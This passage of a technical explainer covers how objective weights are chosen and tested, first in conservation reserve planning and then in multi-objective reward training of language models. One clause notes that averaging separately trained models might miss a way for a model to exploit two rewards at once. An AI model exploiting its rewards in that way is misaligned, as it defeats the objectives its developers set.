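| Farm income | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.275 |
| Carbon, in total | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Best plan | Reedbed | Reedbed | Peat |

If both kinds of carbon are highest under Peat and lowest under Reedbed, splitting carbon into two objectives changes which plan wins, even though the plans are the same.

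The size of the effect for an individual is less certain. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) reviews five experiments on splitting, all of which found differences between the split and unsplit weights. But Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, point out that the earlier studies averaged weights over large groups, and averages tend towards equality whatever individuals do. If one person's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and another's are 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 each, which matches neither person's weights. In a later experiment, Pöyhönen tracked individuals and found that splitting a term lowered its weight for some people and raised it for others.

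Most of these experiments used students and hypothetical decisions. In *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) studied a real case, the regulation of a lake and river system, with local residents as well as students. Marttunen and colleagues report that splitting still affected the weights there, even though participants were instructed to avoid it.

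Marttunen and colleagues also analysed 61 real environmental and energy decisions. In many such decisions, people first weight broad objectives and then divide each objective's weight among its parts. This seems to guard against splitting, but it can cause the opposite error. People avoid giving broad objectives very high or very low weights, so when an objective has few parts, each part ends up with more weight than the parts of an objective with many. The 61 cases showed signs of this error. However, they showed no general tendency towards equal weights, which counts against the simplest version of Jacobi and Hobbs's explanation.

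A planner can test for both errors by asking each stakeholder for weights twice, once for the broad objectives and once for all the detailed terms together. If carbon gets 0.2 as a broad objective but its detailed terms add up to 0.35, the stakeholder should see both numbers and decide which is closer to what they mean.

Conservation planners often avoid the question by giving each group of layers the same total weight. *Quantifying biodiversity trade-offs in the face of widespread renewable and unconventional energy* did this for British Columbia, giving each of 341 smaller land vertebrate species a weight of 0.00294 and each of two disturbance maps a weight of 0.5. Seven large mammal species formed a separate group, so each had nearly 50 times the weight of a bird or frog species.

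### Weights from threat status

Many conservation plans take their weights from a formula rather than interviews. The formula is usually based on the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which sorts species into categories by their risk of extinction. The categories are ranked but have no numerical values, so planners still have to decide how much more a critically endangered species should count than a vulnerable one.

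*Improving the Design of a Conservation Reserve for a Critically Endangered Species* (Taylor, Cadenhead and colleagues, 2017) compared three schemes for weighting species in the mountain forests north-east of Melbourne. It focused on Leadbeater's possum, a small marsupial that nests in hollow trees and lost much of its habitat to wildfire in 2009, but also included two gliding marsupials and the sooty owl. The possum's weight was the same as the owl's in the equal scheme, twice as large in the linear scheme and 100 times as large in the logarithmic scheme.

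They used Zonation to expand the reserves to two sizes that an earlier study of the possum's survival had suggested. The table shows how much of each species' modelled habitat the larger expansion would protect.

| Scheme | Weights (possum, greater glider, owl, yellow-bellied glider) | Possum | Greater glider | Sooty owl | Yellow-bellied glider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 49.2% | 35.5% | 43.5% | 38.7% |
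| Linear | 4, 2, 2, 1 | 60.0% | 36.1% | 41.4% | 37.0% |
| Logarithmic | 0.5, 0.005, 0.005, 0.0005 | 61.5% | 35.8% | 40.0% | 36.5% |

Switching from equal to linear weights raised the possum's coverage by 10.8 percentage points. Switching from linear to logarithmic weights, a much bigger change, added only 1.5 points, because the plan already contained most of the possum habitat it could include within the area allowed. A debate over equal or linear weights would therefore have mattered much more than one over linear or logarithmic weights.

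In the smaller expansion, the plans covered 33.7%, 37.7% and 38.1% of the possum's habitat. The differences were smaller there partly because every plan kept the existing reserves, which already covered 29.6% of the habitat, and added only about 23,000 hectares.

Taylor and colleagues favour the logarithmic scheme because the possum is in such danger. Compared with equal weights, the possum gained 12.3 points under this scheme and the greater glider gained slightly, while the owl lost 3.5 points and the yellow-bellied glider lost 2.2. Taylor and colleagues describe the trade-off between the possum and the other species as acute, but these figures make the choice look easier than that. People can judge these gains and losses without an opinion on whether a weight should be 4 or 0.5.

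Threat status measures a species' risk of extinction, but stakeholders may also care how much an extra hectare would reduce that risk and how much local people value the species.

### Letting users move the weights

A computer tool can show people the consequences of their weights as they set them. *Utilizing multi-objective decision support tools for protected area selection* (Voskamp, Fritz and colleagues, 2023) describes one that compares protected areas around the world. Users choose how much weight to give each conservation objective, and the tool updates the comparison in real time. When the researchers applied it to 1,346 protected areas on land, they found that objectives often conflicted, for example protecting species and protecting intact ecosystems.

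Such a tool lets people experiment with weights instead of treating them as statements of principle. A user who thought they cared only about species can see which intact forests drop down the list and reconsider. But people can also adjust the weights until their favourite site comes first. A facilitator can discourage this by recording each person's weights and reasons before anyone sees a ranking.

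### When the group disagrees

In the coastal example, plan A protects habitat, plan C protects fishing income, and plan B is the compromise. Suppose that half of 100 stakeholders want a weight of 0.7 on habitat and half want 0.3. The average weight is 0.5, exactly on the breakpoint, where A and C tie. If one person changes sides, the average moves to 0.504 or 0.496 and one group gets everything it wanted.

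The next table scores each plan by each group's own weights.

| Plan | Habitat group (w = 0.7) | Income group (w = 0.3) | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.6 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| B | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| C | 4.4 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

Averaging the groups' weights ranks the plans the same way as averaging the groups' scores, because each plan's score is a weighted sum. Its average across groups is Σₖ w̄ₖtₖ, where w̄ₖ is the average weight on term k and tₖ is the plan's score on that term. No set of weights can select B, including the average weights, even though they may look like a compromise.

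Averaging also gives each group a reason to exaggerate. If the income group claims a weight of 0 on habitat instead of 0.3, the average falls to 0.35 and C wins outright. The habitat group can respond by claiming a weight of 1, which brings the average back to 0.5, but then neither group's stated weights reflect what it actually wants.

Giving one group extra influence may be fair, but it settles the dispute in that group's favor without finding a compromise. For example, if the income group's weights count for 60% of the average because its members are poorer, the result is 0.46 and C wins.

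### Negotiating over outcomes

Another approach is to find the best plan for each group and let the groups discuss those plans, so that they have to agree on a plan but not on weights. If the habitat group cares most about one seagrass bed and the income group about one harbour, a plan that protects the seagrass and leaves the harbour open could satisfy both.

The weakness of this approach is that the optimizer returns only A and C, so someone has to search for compromises separately. A plan that scored 7 on both terms would score 7.0 for each group, not far below the 7.6 of that group's favourite plan.

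In *Reconciling diverse viewpoints within systematic conservation planning*, Cunningham, Crick and colleagues (2023) tried a numerical version of this. They were concerned that a dominant viewpoint can suppress marginal ones in a single plan, so they wrote four deliberately simplified "caricature" viewpoints on what conservation should value and looked for a way to reconcile them. They found that a plan built from the spatial similarities and differences between the viewpoints benefited multiple features equitably. Places that several viewpoints favour are an obvious starting point for negotiation. But the researchers invented the viewpoints, so although the result shows that such plans can exist, real opponents might not accept them.

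Getting people to accept a plan is often the harder problem. Araújo (2025), in *Conflicting rationalities limit the uptake of spatial conservation prioritizations*, argues that technically sound plans go unused because they address only the technical question of which sites meet the targets and the economic question of what they cost. Communities also ask whether a plan is fair to them, and politicians ask whether enough powerful people will support it. A plan that ignores both concerns can look as if scientists are trying to take over the decision. Araújo cites a review of 2,456 planning studies, of which only 6% considered social dimensions.

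On this view, asking stakeholders for weights comes too late if scientists have already chosen the terms and the candidate sites. Araújo proposes involving stakeholders from data collection onwards, producing several scenarios instead of one, and having agency leaders negotiate an agreement between the interests. The article is a commentary and doesn't test whether this increases uptake. Araújo also concedes that participation takes more time and money at the start.

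### Protecting the worst-off group

A *max-min* rule chooses the plan whose lowest group score is highest. In the coastal example it selects B, which gives both groups 5.5, while A and C each leave one group with 4.4. B also has the lowest maximum regret, because each group scores 2.1 points less than under its favourite plan, while under A or C one group scores 3.2 points less.

Silvestro, Goria and colleagues propose such a rule for CAPTAIN, the reinforcement-learning planner, in *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Local people would compare pairs of draft plans, mark places such as hunting grounds or sacred sites on a map, and comment in their own words. The software would turn this feedback into a separate reward for each group and train a policy to raise the lowest reward. Silvestro and colleagues rejected a weighted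 average of the groups' rewards because it can produce a compromise that satisfies nobody.

Their proposal, which presents a design but no results, also has a weight, α, that sets how much local feedback counts relative to the biological targets. They suggest varying α to see the trade-offs. Before approaching any community, they would test the system on language models playing local officials and residents. This test would only check the software, because such models represent indigenous knowledge poorly.

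A max-min rule also has drawbacks, because it ignores how many people are in each group. If 99 people belong to the habitat group and one to the income group, the rule still picks B, even though the one person gains 1.1 points and each of the other 99 loses 2.1. Planners therefore need to decide in advance what counts as a group.

The rule also assumes that the groups' scores are comparable. If the habitat group scored plans out of 100 and the income group out of 10, the income group would always appear worse off, and the rule would choose C. Putting both groups on the same scale fixes this, but a score of 4.4 may still not be equally bad for a fishing family and a birdwatcher.

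The rule that Silvestro and colleagues adopt comes from *MaxMin-RLHF*, a 2024 paper on language models by Chakraborty and colleagues. They proved that a single reward model can't represent sufficiently diverse preferences, then trained several reward models and optimized the policy for whichever group it served worst. In their experiments, combining preferences this way raised the win rate for minority groups by more than 33% without making results worse for the majority. But the researchers constructed the groups, for example by having a majority prefer positive film reviews and a minority prefer short ones, so the experiments don't show how a real community would divide.

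### Weights for a kidney exchange

The best-known attempt to have the public set an algorithm's weights involves kidney exchanges, in which a patient's willing but incompatible donor gives to another patient instead. An algorithm matches donors to patients, using priorities that committees have traditionally set.

In *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values* (2020), Freedman and colleagues first asked members of the public which facts about patients should count. They then built eight patient profiles from two ages (30 or 70), two levels of drinking and two states of general health, and asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. To turn the choices into weights they used the Bradley–Terry model, in which people choose profile i over profile j with probability

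pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

If people choose one patient over another 80% of the time, the first patient's weight is four times the second's.

In simulations, using these weights changed which patients received kidneys, and patients with some profiles did clearly worse than under an algorithm with no priorities. But the exact weights mattered little as long as the order of the profiles stayed the same. This is partly because the algorithm first found the largest possible number of transplants and used the weights only to choose between equally large sets of matches. A high weight could never get one patient a kidney if that meant fewer transplants overall. If the algorithm had traded off the weights against the number of transplants, their size could have mattered far more.

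The participants were online volunteers, not patients or donors, and they answered in a single session. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues (2024) tested whether one session is enough by asking people the same questions about who should receive a kidney, repeated in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10–18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision difficult.

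Repeating the questions can reduce this noise. If someone gives their usual answer 85% of the time, a single survey records the other answer 15% of the time. Asking three times and taking the majority reduces that to about 6% if the lapses are independent. Repetition can't help a person who has no settled view, so the analyst should record a range of weights for them instead of a single number.

Some people may not be using weights. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about how they decide which patient should get a kidney. Participants valued the same facts differently, used rules of thumb to simplify hard cases, and sometimes changed their minds as they talked. Someone who always favours the younger patient unless that patient drinks heavily is following a rule with an exception. An analyst can still fit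 weights to that person's choices, but the weights may predict the wrong choice in a case the survey didn't include.

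## Testing the weights of a conservation plan

Interviews with stakeholders usually give a planner a range of defensible weights. To see whether the plan changes within that range, the planner can run a *sensitivity analysis*, a systematic test of how results change when inputs vary. The planner decides what to measure, then varies one weight over several orders of magnitude while holding the others fixed. If the results change sharply between two values, the planner tests more values between them. After doing this for each weight, the planner varies them all together.

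### What to measure

The total score is a poor way to detect when the best plan switches to a different one, because the score changes only gradually as the weights change. The planner still needs it to check the solver's results and to see how much worse the old plan would be under the new weights.

The overlap between two plans shows how much of the map has changed. The Jaccard index measures it as the number of planning units that both plans select, divided by the number that at least one selects. If two plans each select 300 of 1,000 units and share 200, the index is 200/400, or 0.5. *Marxan Good Practices Handbook* (Ardron, Possingham and Klein, 2010) also suggests the kappa statistic, which corrects for the overlap expected by chance. The two plans in this example agree on 80% of the units, counting the 600 that both leave out. Two random plans of the same size would agree on 58% on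 average, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.52. Kappa is unreliable when one plan is much larger than the other.

Units that every plan has to include should be left out of the Jaccard index. Suppose two plans both keep the same 257 units of existing reserve, and each adds 100 new units, with none in common. Their Jaccard index is 0.56 with the existing reserve included and 0 without it.

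Overlap can also be a poor guide to how a change affects species. In the four-site example, the plan with S1 and S3 shares no sites with the plan with S2 and S4, but both cover the same four species. Conversely, two plans of 100 sites might differ by one swapped site, for an overlap index of 0.98. If the site removed has the region's only orchids, their coverage drops from 100% to zero. In a plan for 500 species, that loss would lower average coverage by only 0.2 percentage points. The planner therefore has to record the result for each term and for each feature within it.

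| Change in the plan | Total score near the breakpoint | Overlap | Separate results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Almost the same | Low | Almost the same |
| Reversal | Almost the same | Low | Very different |
| Loss of one rare feature | Almost the same | High | One feature drops sharply |

Marxan gives different plans on different runs, so its users have to compare sets of runs. In one of Ardron and colleagues' examples, with targets of 30%, raising the boundary weight from 0 to 0.0001 cut the average perimeter from 1,978 km to 494 km and increased the area only from 881 km² to 886 km². Among 100 runs at the same weight, the standard deviation of the perimeter was less than 30 km, so chance can't explain the drop in perimeter.

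### A sweep in Tasmania

prioritizr's *Calibrating trade-offs tutorial* works through a sweep for Tasmania, with 1,130 planning units and 33 types of vegetation. Every plan has to contain 17% of each type and keep the 257 units that are already mostly reserve. The solver minimizes the cost of the new land, based on its unimproved value, plus a weight times the length of the boundary.

The tutorial starts with nine weights between 0.1 and 100,000, each about 5.6 times the one before. These runs only need to find the useful range, so the solver can stop within 20% of the optimum or after ten minutes. At a weight of 3,162 the plan becomes a single reserve, and the tutorial uses that weight as the upper limit.

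Planners have to test a wide range of weights because the useful values depend on the units. In an example from Ardron and colleagues, weights of 10, 1 and 0.1 all gave similar, tightly clustered reserves, but the weight that balanced cost against boundary was about 0.0009.

For the second round, the tutorial uses nine evenly spaced weights from 0.1 to 3,162 and has the solver get within 10% of the optimum. The last column of the table shows each increase in cost divided by the accompanying reduction in boundary.

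| Boundary weight | Cost | Boundary (km) | Extra cost per km removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 372 | 2,802.6 | |
| 395 | 1,794 | 1,769.2 | 1.4 |
| 791 | 2,364 | 1,656.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,186 | 2,392 | 1,645.3 | 2.6 |
| 1,581 to 2,372 | 9,738 | 1,289.5 | 20.6 |
| 2,767 to 3,162 | 9,772 | 1,288.7 | 42 |

Raising the weight by a third, from 1,186 to 1,581, made the plan four times as expensive and shortened its boundary by about 22%. Doubling the weight from there, to 3,162, changed almost nothing. A planner who tried only two weights could therefore conclude that the weight matters a lot or hardly at all, depending on which two they tried.

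The jump may be less abrupt than it looks, because the sweep included no weights between 1,186 and 1,581. Weights in that range could produce plans with costs between 2,392 and 9,738.

The even spacing also leaves a large gap at the bottom of the range, between weights of 0.1 and 395, where the cost rises almost fivefold and the boundary shrinks by 37%. Another method in the tutorial found a good plan in that gap, with a cost of 463 and a boundary of 2,285 km. Compared with the plan at a weight of 0.1, it achieves half of that reduction in boundary for an extra cost of 91. Weights of 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 would have covered this part of the range better.

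### One weight from two extreme plans

A method that Cohon, Church and Sheer published in 1979 needs only three runs. The planner finds the cheapest plan and the most compact plan, then calculates

weight = (cost of most compact − cost of cheapest) / (boundary of cheapest − boundary of most compact).

Solving the problem with this weight gives the third plan. (The help page for prioritizr's *calibrate_cohon_penalty* function appears to print this formula with two of the four quantities swapped.)

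At Cohon's weight the two extreme plans have exactly the same total, so these are the same three runs that begin the Eisner–Severance method.

For Tasmania, the method gives a weight of 551 and a plan that costs 2,040, with a boundary of 1,674 km. This looks like a better trade-off than the plan with a weight of 791, which costs 324 more and has a boundary only 18 km shorter.

To look for more breakpoints, the planner can repeat the method with the new plan and either extreme. The method is also the quickest way to investigate the jump in the Tasmanian sweep. The planner would calculate the weight at which the plans costing 2,392 and 9,738 tie, then solve the problem exactly at that weight. If no plan beats them there, no weight will produce a better plan between them, though there may still be unsupported plans between them.

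Cohon's weight is a convenient starting point, but it doesn't measure anyone's preferences. If land in the most compact plan doubled in price, the weight would roughly double too. An agency using that weight would then pay about twice as much to remove a kilometre of boundary, even though nobody cared more about compactness than before.

Ardron and colleagues call this weight a "sweet spot" and say small changes near it are likely to alter the map most. A planner who adopts it as a neutral compromise may therefore be picking an especially sensitive value. In Tasmania, though, costs at weights of 395, 551 and 791 were fairly close, and the fourfold jump came at a much higher weight.

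The result also depends on how well the solver finds the two extremes. Suppose the cheapest plan costs 400 with a boundary of 3,000 km, and the most compact costs 10,000 with a boundary of 1,500 km. The weight is then 6.4. But if another plan is equally compact and costs 13,000, a solver that minimizes only the boundary might return it, giving a weight of 8.4. By default, prioritizr accepts whichever plan the solver returns. A slower setting searches for the cheapest of the most compact plans.

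### Telling a real flip from solver error

The Tasmanian table contains evidence of solver error. If every plan were an exact optimum, the cost per kilometre of boundary removed could only rise from one row to the next, but it falls from 5.0 to 2.6. So at every weight, either the plan at 395 or the plan at 1,186 has a lower total than the plan at 791. The solver could return that plan only because it was allowed to stop early. Checking that raising a weight never worsens its own term wouldn't have revealed the error, because the boundary got shorter at every step.

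An earlier version of prioritizr's *Calibrating trade-offs tutorial* suggests how large these errors are. It minimized cost alone, with no gap allowed, and found a plan costing 354. The plan at a weight of 0.1, where the boundary hardly counts, costs 372, or 5% more.

The error may even have made the big jump appear at too low a weight. The tutorial rescales the boundary lengths, so its weights aren't in cost per kilometre, but Cohon's weight allows a rough conversion. If the two extreme plans behind it were similar to the first and last plans in the table, 551 corresponds to about 6.2 per kilometre and 1,581 to about 17.8. The jump cost more than that, at 20.6 per kilometre of boundary removed. On this estimate, at a weight of 1,581, the plan from 1,186 still had a total about 3% lower than the plan the solver returned. The jump would still be real, but it would happen at a weight nearer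 1,830.

A 10% gap applies to the whole total, including the weighted boundary, so it allows larger errors in cost as the boundary weight rises. By the same conversion, the total at a weight of 1,581 is about 32,000, and 10% of that is more than the full cost of the plan from a weight of 1,186.

A planner with the original files doesn't need this conversion, because they can score every plan from the sweep at every weight. If the old plan still beats the new one at the new weight, the solver failed to find the best plan there. If each plan beats the other at its own weight, their order did reverse, though a third plan might beat both. The solver's gap limits how much better a third plan could be. With the Gurobi and HiGHS solvers, prioritizr reports each plan's gap, which is often smaller than the limit the user set. Solving again on both sides of the jump with a gap near zero should show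 whether the best plan changes, if the computer can solve the problem that precisely.

Marxan doesn't report such a gap, so its users have to rely on repeated runs. Ardron and colleagues varied the penalty for missing targets in a test problem with 99 planning units and 24 features, running the program 100 times at each value. Only five runs met every target with a penalty of 2, but when the penalty was 10, 90% of the runs met them all at a cost within 10% of the optimum.

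Raising the penalty from 200 to 20,000, however, increased the number of runs that missed a target, which couldn't happen with an exact optimizer. The larger penalty made the search worse because it kept the program from passing through imperfect plans on the way to good ones. Someone who compared only those two settings might have blamed the objective rather than the search.

Ardron and colleagues recommend rechecking the search settings after every significant change to the problem, including a new boundary weight. They also suggest running Marxan in batches of 100 and doubling the number of runs until the map of selection frequencies stops changing.

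### When one weight takes over

Casalegno, Bennie and colleagues (2014), in *Regional Scale Prioritisation for Key Ecosystem Services*, ran a much larger test of weights for the English county of Cornwall. They mapped 11 benefits of the landscape, including tourism, farming, stored carbon and wind power, in one-kilometre squares. They sorted the maps into seven groups and ran Zonation 168 times, trying 24 weights from −100 to +100 on each group while leaving the other groups unweighted.

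For each run, they compared the value of the weighted service in the high-priority areas with the combined value of the others. For flood mitigation, weights of 2 and 5 had little effect. A weight of 10 protected more of the land that reduces flooding, with little loss to the other services. Above 10, the priority map closely resembled the input map for flood mitigation, and at 20 and above, the value of the other services fell sharply.

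They used the same version of Zonation as the drop-one study, which values each square by the layer with the largest weighted share of its remaining total there. This helps explain the pattern. Suppose a square has 0.02% of the remaining flood benefit and 0.1% of the remaining tourism value, and tourism has a weight of 1. Tourism sets the square's value until the weight on flood mitigation passes 5. Once that weight is high enough for flood mitigation to set the value of nearly every square, the other ten maps barely affect the ranking, and raising the weight further changes very little.

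The effect of a given weight depended heavily on which service it was applied to. Favouring wind and solar power hardly affected the other services, probably because turbines and solar parks occupy few squares. Negative weights, which push a service out of the priority areas, caused the most abrupt changes. A negative weight on urban development also removed places that people visit from the priority areas, since the squares with some urban development contained 65% of the county's tourism value.

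Casalegno and colleagues chose weights between −5 and +10 because these favoured the chosen service without excessive losses to the others. This is a sensible way to rule out weights that have no effect or dominate the map, but it can't determine how much flood protection Cornwall needs. They also didn't test any weights between 10 and 20, where the largest change for flood mitigation seems to occur.

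### Varying all the weights together

Varying one weight at a time can miss changes in the preferred plan that occur only when several weights change together. Suppose plan P scores 10 for species and nothing for carbon or income, and plan Q scores 3, 2 and 2. With every weight at 1, P has the higher total, 10 to 7. Doubling the weight on either carbon or income raises Q's total only to 9, but doubling both raises it to 11, which is higher than P's.

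Ten terms with five possible values for each weight give almost 10 million combinations, so planners usually sample them at random. *Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* (SMAA) draws many sets of weights, ranks the options under each, and calculates the share of draws in which each option comes first, second and so on. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2023) calls these shares *rank acceptability indices*. It also describes a *pairwise winning index*, the share of draws in which one option beats another.

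We return to the coastal plans, with B at (7, 7) and breakpoints at 0.375 and 0.625, and assume the habitat weight w is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1.

| Plan | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| B | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| C | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% |

Plan B comes first least often, but it never comes last, and it beats each of the other plans individually in 62.5% of draws. It has the best average rank, but an agency that looked only at the first column would discard it.

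SMAA can also find the weights that favour a given plan. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) describes the *central weight vector*, which summarizes the sampled weights that rank an option first. Here the average habitat weight is about 0.81 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.19 for C. Stakeholders may be able to reject one of these weights even if they can't state their own. If no stakeholder thinks habitat should count for four-fifths of the decision, A has little support, even though it ranks first for 37.5% of the sampled weights.

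When planners can't list every plan in advance, they must solve the problem again for each draw of weights. A share of 25% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points with 100 draws and 1.4 with 1,000. Many of those runs will return a plan the planner already has. Williams and Cai (2024), in *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems*, compare ways of choosing weights that reduce this duplication. The latest version of prioritizr can generate many combinations of weights and remove duplicate plans automatically. A faster approximation is to collect distinct plans from a modest number of runs, then score all of them under thousands of random weights, since scoring takes almost no time.

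### What the shares assume

A share of 37.5% means that A wins under 37.5% of the sampled weights. It depends on how the planner samples them and is not the probability that A is the right plan. Arcidiacono and colleagues note that analysts with no information about preferences often give every set of weights the same probability. This choice is not neutral, because the result depends on what the analyst treats as equally likely.

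| How the planner draws the weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| w anywhere from 0 to 1 | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
| w anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ratio of habitat weight to income weight anywhere from 0 to 10 | 83% | 11% | 6% |
| Two random numbers from 0 to 1, each divided by their sum | 30% | 40% | 30% |

The mistake in the last row is easy to make. Dividing random numbers by their sum produces weights that add up to 1, but too many of them fall near 0.5, which favours the compromise. Drawing the numbers from an exponential distribution before dividing avoids this.

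Even correct uniform sampling mostly produces compromises when there are many terms. With two terms, a given term gets more than half the weight in 50% of draws. With three terms this falls to 25%, and with ten to 0.2%. If one stakeholder cares mostly about a single species, a test with ten terms and 1,000 draws will include only about two sets of weights like theirs. Splitting carbon into two terms also doubles its average weight relative to any other term.

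The planner can improve the sample by using preferences that stakeholders have already stated. Suppose they all prefer B to A. That rules out any w above 0.625, and if the remaining values are equally likely, C wins 60% of draws and B wins 40%. Arcidiacono and colleagues also give more probability to weights close to a reference set that fits the stated preferences.

A planner who isn't sure which distribution of weights to use can report the shares under several. The breakpoints at 0.375 and 0.625 are the same in every row of the table, so stakeholders should see them too. Sampling only the weights leaves out uncertainty in the species lists and distribution models, both of which the Egyptian study also varied.

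## Testing the weights of a trained AI system

Each new set of weights for an AI system requires another training run, and even small models take a long time to train. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained language models on mathematics problems. With the simpler of their two methods, a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, took about 14 hours on eight Nvidia H200 processors. At that rate, testing nine weights with three runs each would take more than 3,000 processor-hours.

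The repeat runs are necessary because training is random. A model samples different answers each time and learns from them, so the same settings can produce different trained models. Lu and colleagues tried three algorithms, and with one of them, REINFORCE, models trained with identical settings learned at very different speeds. They therefore trained each setting three times and reported the run that converged fastest. A developer testing weights needs all three results, because an effect smaller than the spread between them could be due to chance.

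Other training settings can matter more than the weights. Lu and colleagues trained REINFORCE models at the same three weightings in two parts of their study, apparently with different learning-rate schedules and limits on the size of each update. Changing the weights within either part moved the average answer length by less than 200 tokens, but the average length at a given weighting differed by 464 to 685 tokens between the two parts.

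Training can also fail to find the best policy, so if a term's score falls when its weight rises, the developer should suspect the training run before the weights.

### Starting from the extremes

A planner using Cohon's method begins with the two most extreme plans. A developer can begin similarly by training a separate model on each term alone.

In *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on CAPTAIN, the reinforcement-learning system for choosing protected areas. They trained policies on different objectives and compared each with random selection, averaging over 250 simulated landscapes. The policy that minimized species loss protected 26% more species than random selection. A policy that minimized the loss of commercially valuable species reduced species losses by only 10.9%. A policy that maximized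 the protected area protected 27.6% more cells by buying the cheapest ones, but it lost 13.6% more species than random selection did.

Replacing one objective with another is like moving all the weight from one term to another. These results show how far apart the outcomes can be, but Silvestro and colleagues didn't test any weights in between, so the outcomes could change gradually or suddenly as the weight shifts.

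Extreme runs can also help a developer decide which weights to test. Lu and colleagues trained separate models for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The accuracy and clarity models stayed close to each other throughout training, while the conciseness model moved steadily away from both. This suggests that the balance between accuracy and clarity probably matters less than the weight on conciseness.

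### Cheaper sweeps and what they miss

*Rewarded soups* (2023) proposes training a separate model for each reward and then averaging the models' parameters. (Machine-learning papers often call these parameters "weights", but they are the numbers inside the network, not the weights in an objective.) If θ₁ stands for the parameters of a model trained for accuracy and θ₂ for those of a model trained for brevity, each blend is

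λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂.

After two training runs, the developer can test λ = 0.1, 0.2 and so on with little computation beyond evaluating each blend. *Rewarded soups* reports that this is an efficient way to get Pareto-optimal models and that it worked across several large-scale tasks.

However, blending with λ = 0.7 does not give the same model as training with a weight of 0.7 on accuracy. In the coastal example, the plan with the best weighted sum switches from C to A when the habitat weight passes 0.5. If A and C were trained models, the blends between them would change continuously, and a developer who looked only at blends would miss the switch. Blending may also miss behaviour that a model would learn only from both rewards together, such as a way to exploit both at once.

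Another approach is a *weight-conditioned policy*, a single model that receives the weights as part of its input. The developer trains it on many weight settings, then varies the weights and compares the answers. The model has to generalize to settings between those it was trained on, so it may smooth over a sharp breakpoint. It also has to fit every trade-off into one network, so a poor result at one setting may reflect the limits of the shared model rather than the effect of those weights.

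Lu and colleagues object that both approaches combine the objectives in fixed proportions and therefore miss unsupported options. This criticism is fair for a conditioned policy trained on weighted sums, but weaker for blending, because a blend doesn't maximize a weighted sum. A blend could produce an unsupported compromise like plan B, or something worse than B in every respect.

### Two cases where the weights hardly mattered

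Lu and colleagues compared three sets of fixed weights on accuracy, conciseness and clarity. With GRPO, the results were:

| Weights on accuracy, conciseness and clarity | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.837 | 650 | 0.970 |
| 0.334, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.832 | 687 | 0.935 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.832 | 701 | 0.962 |

Doubling the accuracy weight from 0.25 to 0.5 left accuracy at about 0.83. The other two weights fell by a third, so accuracy's weight relative to each of them tripled. Answers became slightly longer, as expected with less weight on conciseness.

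The terms may not have competed much, because the clarity reward only checked for explicit steps, marked by words such as "first" and "second", which a model can add without getting the mathematics wrong. The figures are also averages over the Pareto-optimal checkpoints that each run passed through, which could hide differences between the final models. The result may not hold for other models. When Lu and colleagues tried Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, shorter answers were consistently less accurate.

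*LatentWeave* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found only small effects. Its method adjusts a model's internal state, not its parameters, while the model answers a question about an image. The adjustments follow a reward with four terms: consistent reasoning, a correct answer, a complete answer, and an understanding of the question. Four sets of weights gave accuracies from 70.5% to 72.0% on one benchmark and from 61.4% to 63.2% on another. Raising the weight on correctness from 0.40 to 0.70, at the expense of the other terms, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on each benchmark.

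The whole method raised accuracy on the two benchmarks by about six points, so the choice of weights affected roughly a quarter of the gain. But the method penalizes large changes from the model's original internal state, and it starts over with each question. Training can change a model much more, because each update builds on the previous ones.

### When a heavier weight lowers its own score

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) got a much more dramatic result in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to turn written descriptions of business procedures into diagrams. The reward had three terms, each scored from 0 to 1. Syntax measured whether a diagram followed 16 rules, readability measured how simple it was, and fidelity measured how well it matched a reference diagram. An invalid diagram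 scored −1.

Llama scored lower on each objective when that objective had more weight. Its syntax score fell from 0.926 with equal weights to 0.662 when syntax received 60% of the weight and the other two terms 20% each. Emphasizing readability lowered its readability score from 0.934 to 0.813, and emphasizing fidelity lowered its fidelity score from 0.594 to 0.564. Qwen's scores changed less. When each objective had more weight, Qwen's syntax score barely changed, its readability score rose from 0.923 to 0.946, and its fidelity score fell from 0.567 to 0.548.

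With an exact optimizer, raising a term's weight couldn't lower that term's value. As with the Tasmanian plans, we can check for a missed optimum by scoring each result under the weights used for the other. The table gives these scores, based on the published averages and counting only valid diagrams.

| Term with 60% of the weight | Llama trained on these weights | Llama trained on equal weights | Qwen trained on these weights | Qwen trained on equal weights |
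|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.684 | 0.861 | 0.832 | 0.831 |
| Readability | 0.781 | 0.864 | 0.848 | 0.845 |
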